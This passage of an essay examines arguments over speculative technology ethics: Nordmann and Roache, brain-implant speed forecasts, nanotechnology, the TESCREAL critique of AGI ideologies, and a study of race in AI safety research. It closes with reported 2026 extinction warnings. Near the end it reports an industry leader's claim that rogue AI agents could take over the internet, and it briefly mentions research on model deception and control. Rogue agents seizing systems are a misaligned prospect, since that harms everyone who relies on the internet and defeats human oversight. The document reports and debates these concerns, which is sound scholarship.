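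The contrast is a good one, but people do prepare for the "then" while the "if" is still uncertain. In 2008 a Dutch government commission recommended planning for the sea to rise by up to 1.3 metres by 2100, the top of its plausible range rather than the most likely outcome. It could do this responsibly because it could estimate the range from measurements and known physics, which nobody could do for immortality. So the global warming example supports a distinction between futures that people can estimate and futures that they can't, rather than between the present and the future.

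### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's displacement critique also needs the premise that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people must not squander on incredible futures. If debating a badly founded vision took no attention away from other issues, the vision would do little harm. The Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics*, which discusses his argument, describes the problem as an opportunity cost, because people who worry about something that may never happen have less time for other things.

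Nordmann had several neglected subjects in mind. Deep-brain stimulation uses electrodes to relieve tremors or severe depression, but it can also alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Radio tags and other devices were creating "smart environments" that might influence how people behave. New materials deserved attention because plastics had been among the most important technologies of the twentieth century. He also thought the possible toxicity of nanoparticles was a real problem that ethicists had been right to take up.

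In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that much of the work on the ethics of nanotechnology had run too far ahead of the science. Three researchers in Toronto had warned in 2003 that the ethics was lagging behind, but by 2009 there was a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, which assumed that psychology and linguistics would advance as quickly as sensors. They also worried that doctors would be able to diagnose more diseases than they could treat, which took the new diagnostic power for granted, although more data does not improve diagnosis until somebody links it to a disease. Meanwhile, they paid little attention to remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

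Nordmann and Rip also noticed that promoters of the boldest visions were the first to call for ethical debate, because philosophers who discuss a technology's dangers make its power more believable. They wanted ethicists to check the quality of promises and to discuss nanotechnologies separately, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions.

But the growth they described weakens the scarcity premise. If a shortage of papers can give way to more than a hundred within six years, the supply of ethical attention is not fixed. Exciting technologies can also bring in money for ethics. The Human Genome Project set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, credit this work with useful guidelines and legislation, even though the medical forecasts behind it were far too optimistic. Francis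 Collins, who led the project, imagined in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would use a battery of genetic tests to choose preventive drugs for a healthy 23-year-old. Without the genome project, that money would probably not have gone to the ethics of malaria. Individual philosophers still have limited time, though, and journals have limited pages.

Nordmann did not measure, either alone or with Rip, how much attention the neglected subjects would have received without the speculation. Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, cites a study which found that enhancement grew more than any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine in recent decades, but this could happen without any other subject shrinking. Rueda also reports that Google Scholar returned far more results for "human enhancement" than for "poverty ethics",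 but few people who write about the ethics of poverty would use the latter phrase.

The premise also requires that people who stop speculating turn their attention to something more useful. Rueda mentions the "10/90 gap" in global health, where only 10% of research funds go to conditions that account for 90% of the world's burden of disease. Transhumanists did not cause that gap, and it would not close if people stopped discussing immortality.

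Present technologies can attract speculation too. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles on whether deep-brain stimulation changes patients' personality or sense of self. They found a growing philosophical literature and very little primary research to support it. Nordmann and Rip had asked ethicists to study deep-brain stimulation because it already existed, but many wrote about it with little data on these effects.

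### Roache's reply

Roache answered Nordmann in the journal that had published his paper, calling the issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists, scientists and others should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, whether the problems ethicists work on are current or likely. A remote issue can deserve more work than a trivial current one.

King and colleagues reconstruct the argument in three steps. First, some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good. Second, people should find out which ones, so that they can avoid the harm and pursue the good, and this requires ethical judgement. Third, ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities. Roache added that ordinary moral thinking already consists largely of weighing future events, many of which never happen. If ethicists had to wait until a technology was imminent, science would develop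 without moral guidance and they could only deal with the results. Roache cited embryo selection to avoid genetic disorders and carbon capture to limit global warming as valuable projects that began with a moral concern and a speculative solution.

The history of bioethics gives her some support. Leon Kass and Paul Ramsey were arguing about in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, several years before the first such baby was born in 1978. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* nevertheless contrasted nanoethics with bioethics, which it said had begun with technologies that already existed. Nordmann similarly praised the ethics of reproduction for following closely behind new techniques.

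Roache used more dramatic examples to show that people take unlikely outcomes seriously. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. When a child is lost in a cave, people send rescuers even if the child is probably dead. Roache also gave the example of bacteria that resist every antibiotic. Doctors still had drugs that worked, so a rule against considering future problems would have excluded this one. She also distrusted judgements about what is "socially beneficial", which fads and prejudice can easily distort.

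King and colleagues reject most of this evidence. Genetic disorders and global warming were already problems when people looked for solutions. Resistant bacteria were no longer a future problem either, because penicillin-resistant infections had already complicated the influenza pandemic of 1957 and 1958. The lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs feared a black hole. By the same reasoning, chemists would have to stop making new compounds, since one might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. They also argue that if children are lost in different caves and rescuers are scarce, the rescuers should start with those they are most likely to save.

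The last reply is less damaging than it seems. Suppose one cave holds one child with an even chance of rescue, and another holds twenty children who each have a one in ten chance. Going to the first cave saves half a child on average, and going to the second saves two. Rescuers who always chose the cave with the better odds for each child would let more children die. This supports Roache's view that people should consider how much is at stake as well as how likely it is.

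King and colleagues also argue that Roache's reasoning would require ethicists to evaluate every possible future, since they can't know in advance which ones matter. Her argument doesn't require that much, because people can dismiss most possibilities after a quick look, as the World Health Organization did when it screened its lists of future health technologies.

But likelihood matters, even on Roache's own terms. Suppose a year's work on hospital hygiene would certainly save 100 lives, and a year's work on preparing for an artificial plague would save 100,000 if the plague came. If the chance of the plague is one in a thousand, the two projects are equally valuable. If it is one in 100,000, the plague work would save one life on average. Anyone who wants to maximise value has to estimate that chance, and for many speculative technologies nobody can do so to within a factor of a hundred.

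This makes another of Nordmann's complaints more important than Roache allowed. He had argued that speculative debate makes remote outcomes seem more likely than they are. Roache set this aside because she didn't think it was a compelling case against speculation by itself. She may be right, but exaggerated probabilities would distort the comparison she recommends.

She also set aside Nordmann's claim that questions about a transformed humanity are unintelligible. He thought nobody could judge whether the species would be better off with more people like Gandhi, and that enthusiasts therefore imagine the human being as a machine that can run faster or last longer. This complaint is weaker, because someone who hopes for twenty more healthy years knows well enough what they are hoping for.

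Nordmann never gave a reliable way to recognise an incredible future in advance. He suggested that ethicists examine the visions behind research that is already funded. That would catch a good deal of hype, but funders also follow fashions, and some dangers are not connected to any funded research. He also did not explain why ethicists should put off a serious problem because it lies in the future. Rueda observes that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

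Later writers mostly took positions between the two. King and colleagues give priority to current and imminent problems unless something more important is at stake. Rueda accepts that attention is limited, but concludes that enhancement should get less of it rather than none. Rueda also distinguishes speculation, which is useful for testing moral theories, from "anticipatory ethics", in which ethicists work with scientists to map several plausible futures and influence which one comes about. Grunwald allows speculation if people are clear about what they know and don't know, but would not call it applied ethics.

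### From 2 bits a minute to speech

Nordmann's most detailed example, which can now be checked, came from the unpublished minutes of a 2006 workshop on links between brains and computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might allow such links to match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought the participants were treating Moore's law as if it applied to brains.

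In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second, or 2,340 bits a minute. The workshop's phrase could mean growth by a constant ratio, in which case a twentyfold rise in four years is a factor of about 2.1 a year, and the remaining 58.5-fold rise would take another five and a half years. It could also mean growth by a constant amount, in which case a rise of 38 bits a minute in four years is 9.5 a year, and the remaining 2,300 would take 242 years.

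| Growth after 2006 | Year in which the link matches speech |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by 2.1 every year, as from 2002 to 2006 | 2011 |
| Doubled every two years, as in Moore's law | 2018 |
| Raised by 9.5 bits a minute every year, as from 2002 to 2006 | 2248 |

The first and last rows fit both of the workshop's measurements exactly, so the measurements are equally consistent with 2011 and 2248. The workshop's date is closest to the one in the Moore's law row, which suggests that Nordmann was right about where the workshop's date came from.

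(The units are rough. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, which is how computers store them, while Coupé and colleagues measured information in a way that allows for how predictable speech is. Counting words avoids the problem. Five letters a minute is about one word, against roughly 150 in conversation, and this moves the earliest date by only a year or so.)

No implant had come near the speed of speech by 2020. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could produce 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words, by imagining writing by hand. In August 2023 Willett's group reported that a woman with motor neurone disease had communicated at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. On the same day Sean Metzger and colleagues in California reported 78 words a minute from a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. In both cases about a quarter of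 the words were wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported up to 97.5% accuracy with another patient, though at only about 32 words a minute.

The workshop was therefore wrong about the date, but within three years of that date implants had reached about half the speed of conversation. Linear growth would have produced only about five words a minute by 2023, while continued exponential growth at the 2002 to 2006 rate would have passed ordinary speech more than a decade before then. The actual increase averaged a little under 30% a year.

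Nordmann argued that no existing trend led from controlling a cursor to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech, because thoughts have meaning and scientists, after centuries of trying, may be no closer to finding them in the brain. But the workshop had forecast only the speed of communication, and the engineers of 2023 didn't need a theory of thought. They recorded the signals with which the brain tries to move the lips, tongue and jaw, and used machine learning and a model of likely word sequences to turn them into text. The earlier trend included no sign of this method, so Nordmann was right to distrust it as an explanation, even though the outcome was much closer to the forecast than he expected.

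Nordmann's list of foreshortened conditionals also included privacy of thought. In 2020 Hansson similarly complained, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, that speculative scenarios had taken up much of the attention in neuroethics. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues found that speech implants could pick up some words that patients only imagined saying, and they tested a safeguard that requires the patient to think of a password before decoding starts. Chile had already amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. It is hard to show that earlier philosophical work helped with either measure, but the problem the philosophers described did arise.

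The American company Second Sight sold an implant that gave blind people limited vision, then ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it. More than 350 people were left with ageing devices in their eyes that nobody was obliged to repair. Nordmann and Hansson wanted ethicists to notice ordinary problems like this one, which arose sooner than the speculative ones about mind reading.

### Molecular manufacturing and nanoparticle toxicity

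The engineer Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which described machines that would build things atom by atom. He also described how self-copying machines might turn the world into "grey goo". The idea dominated public perceptions of the field for so long that he came to regret the term. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines, so governments could remove the danger by banning them. Two years earlier, Bostrom had put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of extinction risks.

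Nordmann's example of foreshortening was the claim that people must reorganise the economy for global abundance if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes ordinary goods by molecular manufacturing. The forecast hasn't failed, because the period runs until 2057, but ethicists who postponed the subject in 2007 have so far lost nothing by waiting.

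Concern about nanoparticles led to ordinary safety work. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended an exposure limit for nanotubes in 2013, and a year later the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its food safety authority could not rule out that the particles, some of which are nanoparticles, damage DNA. Nobody knows how much illness these measures have prevented, but they dealt with materials that people were already making, inhaling or eating.

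King and colleagues think grey goo probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to such problems. The British case gives some reason to doubt this. In 2003, amid newspaper stories about grey goo and Prince Charles's interest in the subject, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report discussed grey goo in a short annex and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. It is at least as plausible that alarm over grey goo brought nanoparticles to the government's attention as that the government would have commissioned the same study anyway.

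## The TESCREAL paper and the charge of eugenic roots

Nordmann complained mainly that transhumanists made remote possibilities look imminent. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a more serious charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. They argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI come from eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by influencing who has children, and that these ideals lead AI companies to harm people now.

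Both authors knew the people they were writing about. Gebru says Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it.

### The seven ideologies and the case for grouping them

TESCREAL stands for the ideologies in the table. Their names and definitions mostly follow the non-profit Globaia's digest of the paper.

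| Ideology | Central belief | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome basic human limits | Nick Bostrom, Max More, David Pearce |
| Extropianism | Free individuals and markets should expand intelligence, order and lifespan without limit | Max More, Tom Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
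| Cosmism (the modern form) | Humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, using probability theory and knowledge of common biases | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
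| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

Torres explained in a 2023 discussion, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the acronym began as a convenience. Mentioning Bostrom alone meant explaining that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew the leading modern cosmist well, influenced rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Repeating such a list for every person made the paper unmanageable.

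But Gebru and Torres also think the seven ideologies belong together. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes four features they find in all seven. First, the ideologies descend from eugenics through transhumanism, and many people belong to several of the communities. Second, they promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. Third, discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are common among their followers. Fourth, wealthy backers give them influence over the technology industry. Gebru and Torres draw on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

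In their argument about descent, Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change the population over generations by encouraging people with "desirable" traits to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people and did not repeal its law until 1979, according to an article from the University of Fribourg. The second wave followed the development of genetic engineering, which made it possible in principle to alter people within one generation. Its supporters want individuals to choose such changes for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this wave.

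The TESCREAL paper then turns from the ideologies' origins to the conduct they encourage. If a being's value comes from its intelligence, a machine with far more intelligence looks like a worthy goal. If the future could hold 10⁵⁸ people, one of Bostrom's estimates, the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty are a tiny fraction of those who count. A TIME profile of Gebru describes this as a claim about what the ideologies predispose their followers to tolerate. According to Jaiswal, the paper lists the results as systems with no defined purpose, heavy use of natural resources, companies that avoid responsibility by describing software as if it were a person, and the use of the word "safety" to make the whole enterprise look protective.

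### Ties of people and money

The personal and institutional ties are well documented. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and the investor Jaan Tallinn helped fund both Yudkowsky's institute and Anthropic. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had set out to get rich so that he could give his money to effective altruist causes, put about $500 million into Anthropic, most of what the company had raised by then.

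Other investors soon outspent Bankman-Fried. In 2023 Amazon and Google together committed up to $6 billion to Anthropic, and in 2024 the administrators of his bankrupt exchange sold its shares in the company. The paper also says that billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total probably includes commercial investments, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, had given away only a few billion dollars by then, much of it for global health. A donor to an institute that studies superintelligence probably shares some of its beliefs, but an investor in an AI company may only want a return.

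### Whether transhumanism is eugenics

Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was certainly a eugenicist. He had supported eugenics for decades by the time he wrote his 1957 essay on the idea. Globaia's digest wrongly places the idea's development during his presidency of the British Eugenics Society, which ran from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its hereditary quality was declining, and called for new techniques of human reproduction.

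It is less clear that today's transhumanists inherited the idea from him. If More is right that they coined the name independently, the shared name is weak evidence that they did, although eugenic ideas could have reached the movement in other ways.

Gebru and Torres also cite more recent evidence, of varying strength. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the eugenicist's worry that humanity could become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. But Bostrom largely dismisses the worry in the same passage, noting that IQ scores had been rising and concluding that human evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it.

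More damaging evidence comes from the Extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom wrote in a 1996 message that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the message. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that suggested genes partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups.

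The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, people lost points for having an IQ of 100 and could gain them only above 120. The score was low for people who worked on poverty or climate change and highest for those who worked on AI. This is good evidence that some people at the centre ranked others by intelligence and valued work on AI above work on poverty. The score has nothing to do with who should have children, so it supports the charge of elitism better than the charge of eugenics.

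Much of the remaining dispute is about what the word "eugenics" means. Torres says that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, called liberal eugenics. The term is used in bioethics, where the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended a position under that name. In his apology, Bostrom rejected eugenics in the common sense of the word but supported some practices that fit the academic sense, such as genetic screening of embryos during fertility treatment. Many ordinary parents and public hospitals also practise eugenics in that broad sense. Anyone who uses the word this way still has to explain what is wrong with the practice, because people's horror at forced sterilisation doesn't automatically apply to a choice parents make for themselves.

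Torres offers one such reason, that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. Parents might feel unable to refuse an enhancement if most other children in the class had it, or if insurers began to ask why a child had a preventable disability. This worry is serious, and would be just as serious if Huxley had never written about either subject. It applies much less clearly to AGI, which changes nobody's genes. The most direct link is Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted "transhuman AGI", machines that would themselves be posthumans. Yet Gebru said she had barely needed to think about him before working on the paper, because he "wasn't super influential" in her part of the field.

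### What drives the race to build AGI

The paper argues that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", even though many participants don't hold them. This claim is most plausible for the early years. When DeepMind began in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, neither had anything to sell and most researchers thought AGI was remote, so it helped to have founders and donors who believed that superintelligence would decide humanity's future.

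The goal of human-level AI is older than these communities. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who object to making it the "north-star goal" of AI research, cite the 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave the field its name. Gebru answers that scholars have found eugenic undertones in AI from that generation onwards. That might show a shared prejudice about intelligence, but it makes the seven later ideologies less necessary to the explanation.

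Commercial motives now explain much of the push for more capable AI. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and their investors would want better models even if nobody in the company had heard of Bostrom. Governments also have economic and security motives. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 for both reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek openly pursues AGI and has no known place in the network that Gebru and Torres describe. American officials can also support AI development because they fear falling behind China, without believing in a posthuman future.

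Gebru herself gives these motives considerable weight. Interviewed by Satyanarayana (2026) in *Timnit Gebru*, she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said its incentives must stop coming from corporations and the military. In 2023 she had described the bundle as a secular religion that suits large corporations, because its message to billionaires is to save humanity rather than give up their wealth or treat their workers better. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduced a podcast with her by asking whether the story of a godlike AI is a marketing scheme to seize resources and concentrate power.

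These explanations can be combined. Believers could have started the race, and companies could have kept it going while borrowing the believers' language. But the remedy depends on the main cause. Arguing people out of longtermism should slow the race if belief is driving it, but if the main causes are profit and national rivalry, companies could stop talking about utopia and keep building at the same speed.

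The same doubt applies to the argument about present harms. Gebru mentions a Kenyan worker who filtered disturbing text for OpenAI and said he lost his family because of five months of this work. She argues that such harms are "just blips on the way to utopia" from a cosmic perspective. But Sama, the contractor that employed OpenAI's workers in Kenya, also moderated content for Facebook there, and in 2022 *Time* reported that it paid some of those moderators as little as $1.50 an hour. Facebook's moderation work was not part of an attempt to build a posthuman civilisation. Ordinary cost-cutting is enough to explain both cases, though belief in a glorious future may make it easier for an executive to accept the result.

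### Fear and enthusiasm as one vision

Gebru and Torres describe those who fear AI and those who want it developed faster as two sides of the same coin. Torres says that both groups imagine people becoming digital, living for ever and colonising space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, have more or less identical visions of the future. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* notes that Andreessen, a venture capitalist and accelerationist, for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

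This is accurate for many leading figures, and it explains why people who disagree so bitterly share so much vocabulary. It is less useful for predicting what they will do, because people who want the same outcome can support opposite policies if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building more powerful AI. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and it lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together among the ideas it opposes. Pérez-Urbina notes that longtermism can either motivate criticism of AI or make building AGI look like a necessity.

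Gebru's best example of someone on both sides is Musk, who, she says, warns of apocalypse whenever he doesn't control the leading company and then starts his own. She recalls that he announced xAI the day after the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In fact, he had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared, which is no more flattering. Musk's behaviour fits the pattern well, but it is weak evidence about signatories who had no company to promote.

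### The objections and the authors' answers

Critics say the label merges rival camps. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute, called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that overlooks how far the seven ideologies it names contradict one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

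The complaint about thought experiments seems fair in at least one case. Torres illustrates rationalism with Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye. Yudkowsky answered that the specks would be worse. His answer reflects his theory of value, but it doesn't show that he would hurt anyone, just as a philosopher's willingness to divert a runaway trolley doesn't suggest that they would push people in front of trains.

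Another objection is that the argument works by association. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the account highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does little to answer the point about missing history. Gebru and Torres have a better reply on individuals. They accept that many people who work on AI don't hold these views, or don't know how close they are to people who do, and say that their claim is about the ideologies rather than everyone who works near them. This avoids accusing engineers unfairly, but it also makes the causal claim harder to test, because finding people at AI companies who don't hold these views would not count against it.

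Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the hardest cases for the TESCREAL argument. Gebru said in 2023 that neither had belonged to the bundle. She thinks they came to fear extinction because deep learning researchers had mixed with people who did belong, and she says Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Even if she is right about Bengio, Tegmark might have persuaded him with a good argument.

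*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the TESCREAL charge under "failures in integrity" among criticisms that people in AI ethics make of people in AI alignment. The category fits because the charge concerns whether a community deserves trust and authority rather than whether its warnings are true.

The concept of AI safety is also distinct from particular conceptions of it, just as philosophers say that people share a concept of justice but disagree about what justice requires. The concept is roughly that AI should not do serious harm. On one conception, the harms that matter most are loss of control and human extinction. On another, they include wrongful arrests and biased medical software. Gebru and Torres criticise the first conception but use the concept themselves when they complain that AGI companies build unsafe products. Torres similarly argues that a person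 can care about climate change and nuclear waste for the sake of later generations without accepting a duty to fill the universe with as many people as possible.

### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres conclude by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They argue in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test a system whose uses are undefined. A hospital can check a program that reads chest X-rays against known diagnoses. A chatbot may have to give legal advice, write software and comfort a lonely teenager, and no list of tests covers everything people will ask of it.

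This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors, including Gebru's former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, oppose AGI as a goal on the separate ground that emphasizing it makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals.

Gebru's earlier research suggests that the recommendation would make failures easier to find, but somebody would still have to look for them and have the power to act. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Each program had one task with a clear right answer, so the researchers could measure the errors precisely. But the companies had sold the programs anyway, and the software that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams also had a well-defined task.

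Following the recommendation has also come to mean giving up more, because general-purpose models now solve open problems in mathematics, a task few people would have thought to specify in advance. Gebru's preferred example of good work is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that uses a small budget to build tools for reviving a language.

### Anti-Blackness and AI safety research

Researchers have since used the TESCREAL account as a starting point for their own studies. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people because of the field's intellectual roots. Their main theoretical source is the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as the human being in general and defines him against Black people as the inferior "other". If she is right, a field that sets out to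 protect "humanity" may count a harm as a catastrophe only if it would also reach well-off white men.

Silva and Oduro tested part of this on 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to sort the papers into safety, ethics and other research based on their titles and abstracts. A second model from a different family matched 98% of the decisions about whether to keep a paper for closer study, and one author reviewed the disagreements.

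| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Silva and Oduro say that safety has overshadowed ethics, and in 2025 it did overtake ethics in the number of papers. But whether their figures show that race-focused work was displaced depends on what displacement means. The number of race-focused papers quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose from about 0.24% to 0.34%, but their share of safety and ethics papers combined fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. These counts can't show how many race-focused papers there would have been if safety research had not grown.

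Safety and ethics papers differ much more in content. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Safety researchers mostly measured models, and only about 1% of their papers studied people.

Some of this follows from the definitions. The study classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless its main subject was the safety of the most advanced models, a rule that tended to exclude papers about race from the safety category. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer three checks that they consider independent of the categories. One, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety. The other two are better. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described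 racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

The definition is also only one conception of safety, chosen because it resembles the one in AI companies' own policies. Most of those policies, with the exception of NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. The definition therefore suits a study of what companies treat as urgent, but it isn't evidence that safety has to exclude racism. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, uses a broader definition.

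Some of the race-focused papers found that safety measures can harm speakers of African American English. These measures include filters for toxic language, which may treat the dialect as offensive, and training meant to make models behave well. The researchers presented these findings as ethics research, but even someone who cares only about whether safety methods work has reason to want them in the safety literature.

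None of this tests the eugenics argument. Silva and Oduro coded race only in safety and ethics papers, without comparing them with ordinary technical research. If papers on computer vision or faster training mention Black communities just as rarely, the lack of such mentions in safety papers may come from the habits of computer science in general. The safety papers were also rarely about apocalypse. Nearly three-quarters concerned how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave, while only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

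## The extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026 and the distraction argument

Whenever a warning about extinction has become news, critics have complained that such talk distracts people from what AI already does. They did so in the spring and summer of 2023 and again in September 2026. This complaint takes far less space to explain than the argument that traces AI companies' ideals to eugenics.

### The letters of 2023 and the replies

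On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The letter asked whether people should develop non-human minds that might one day replace them, but it also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. Its proposals included watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

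The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter. They replied that the harms of AI are real and present, and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed those proposals.

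On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention present harms. In an editorial a month later, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

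*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, made the complaint most carefully. It said that most of the people raising the alarm were sincere but had not considered the side effects of doing so. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative.

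### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

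Four days later, the leaders of the biggest AI companies joined in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it. Amodei wrote that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months.

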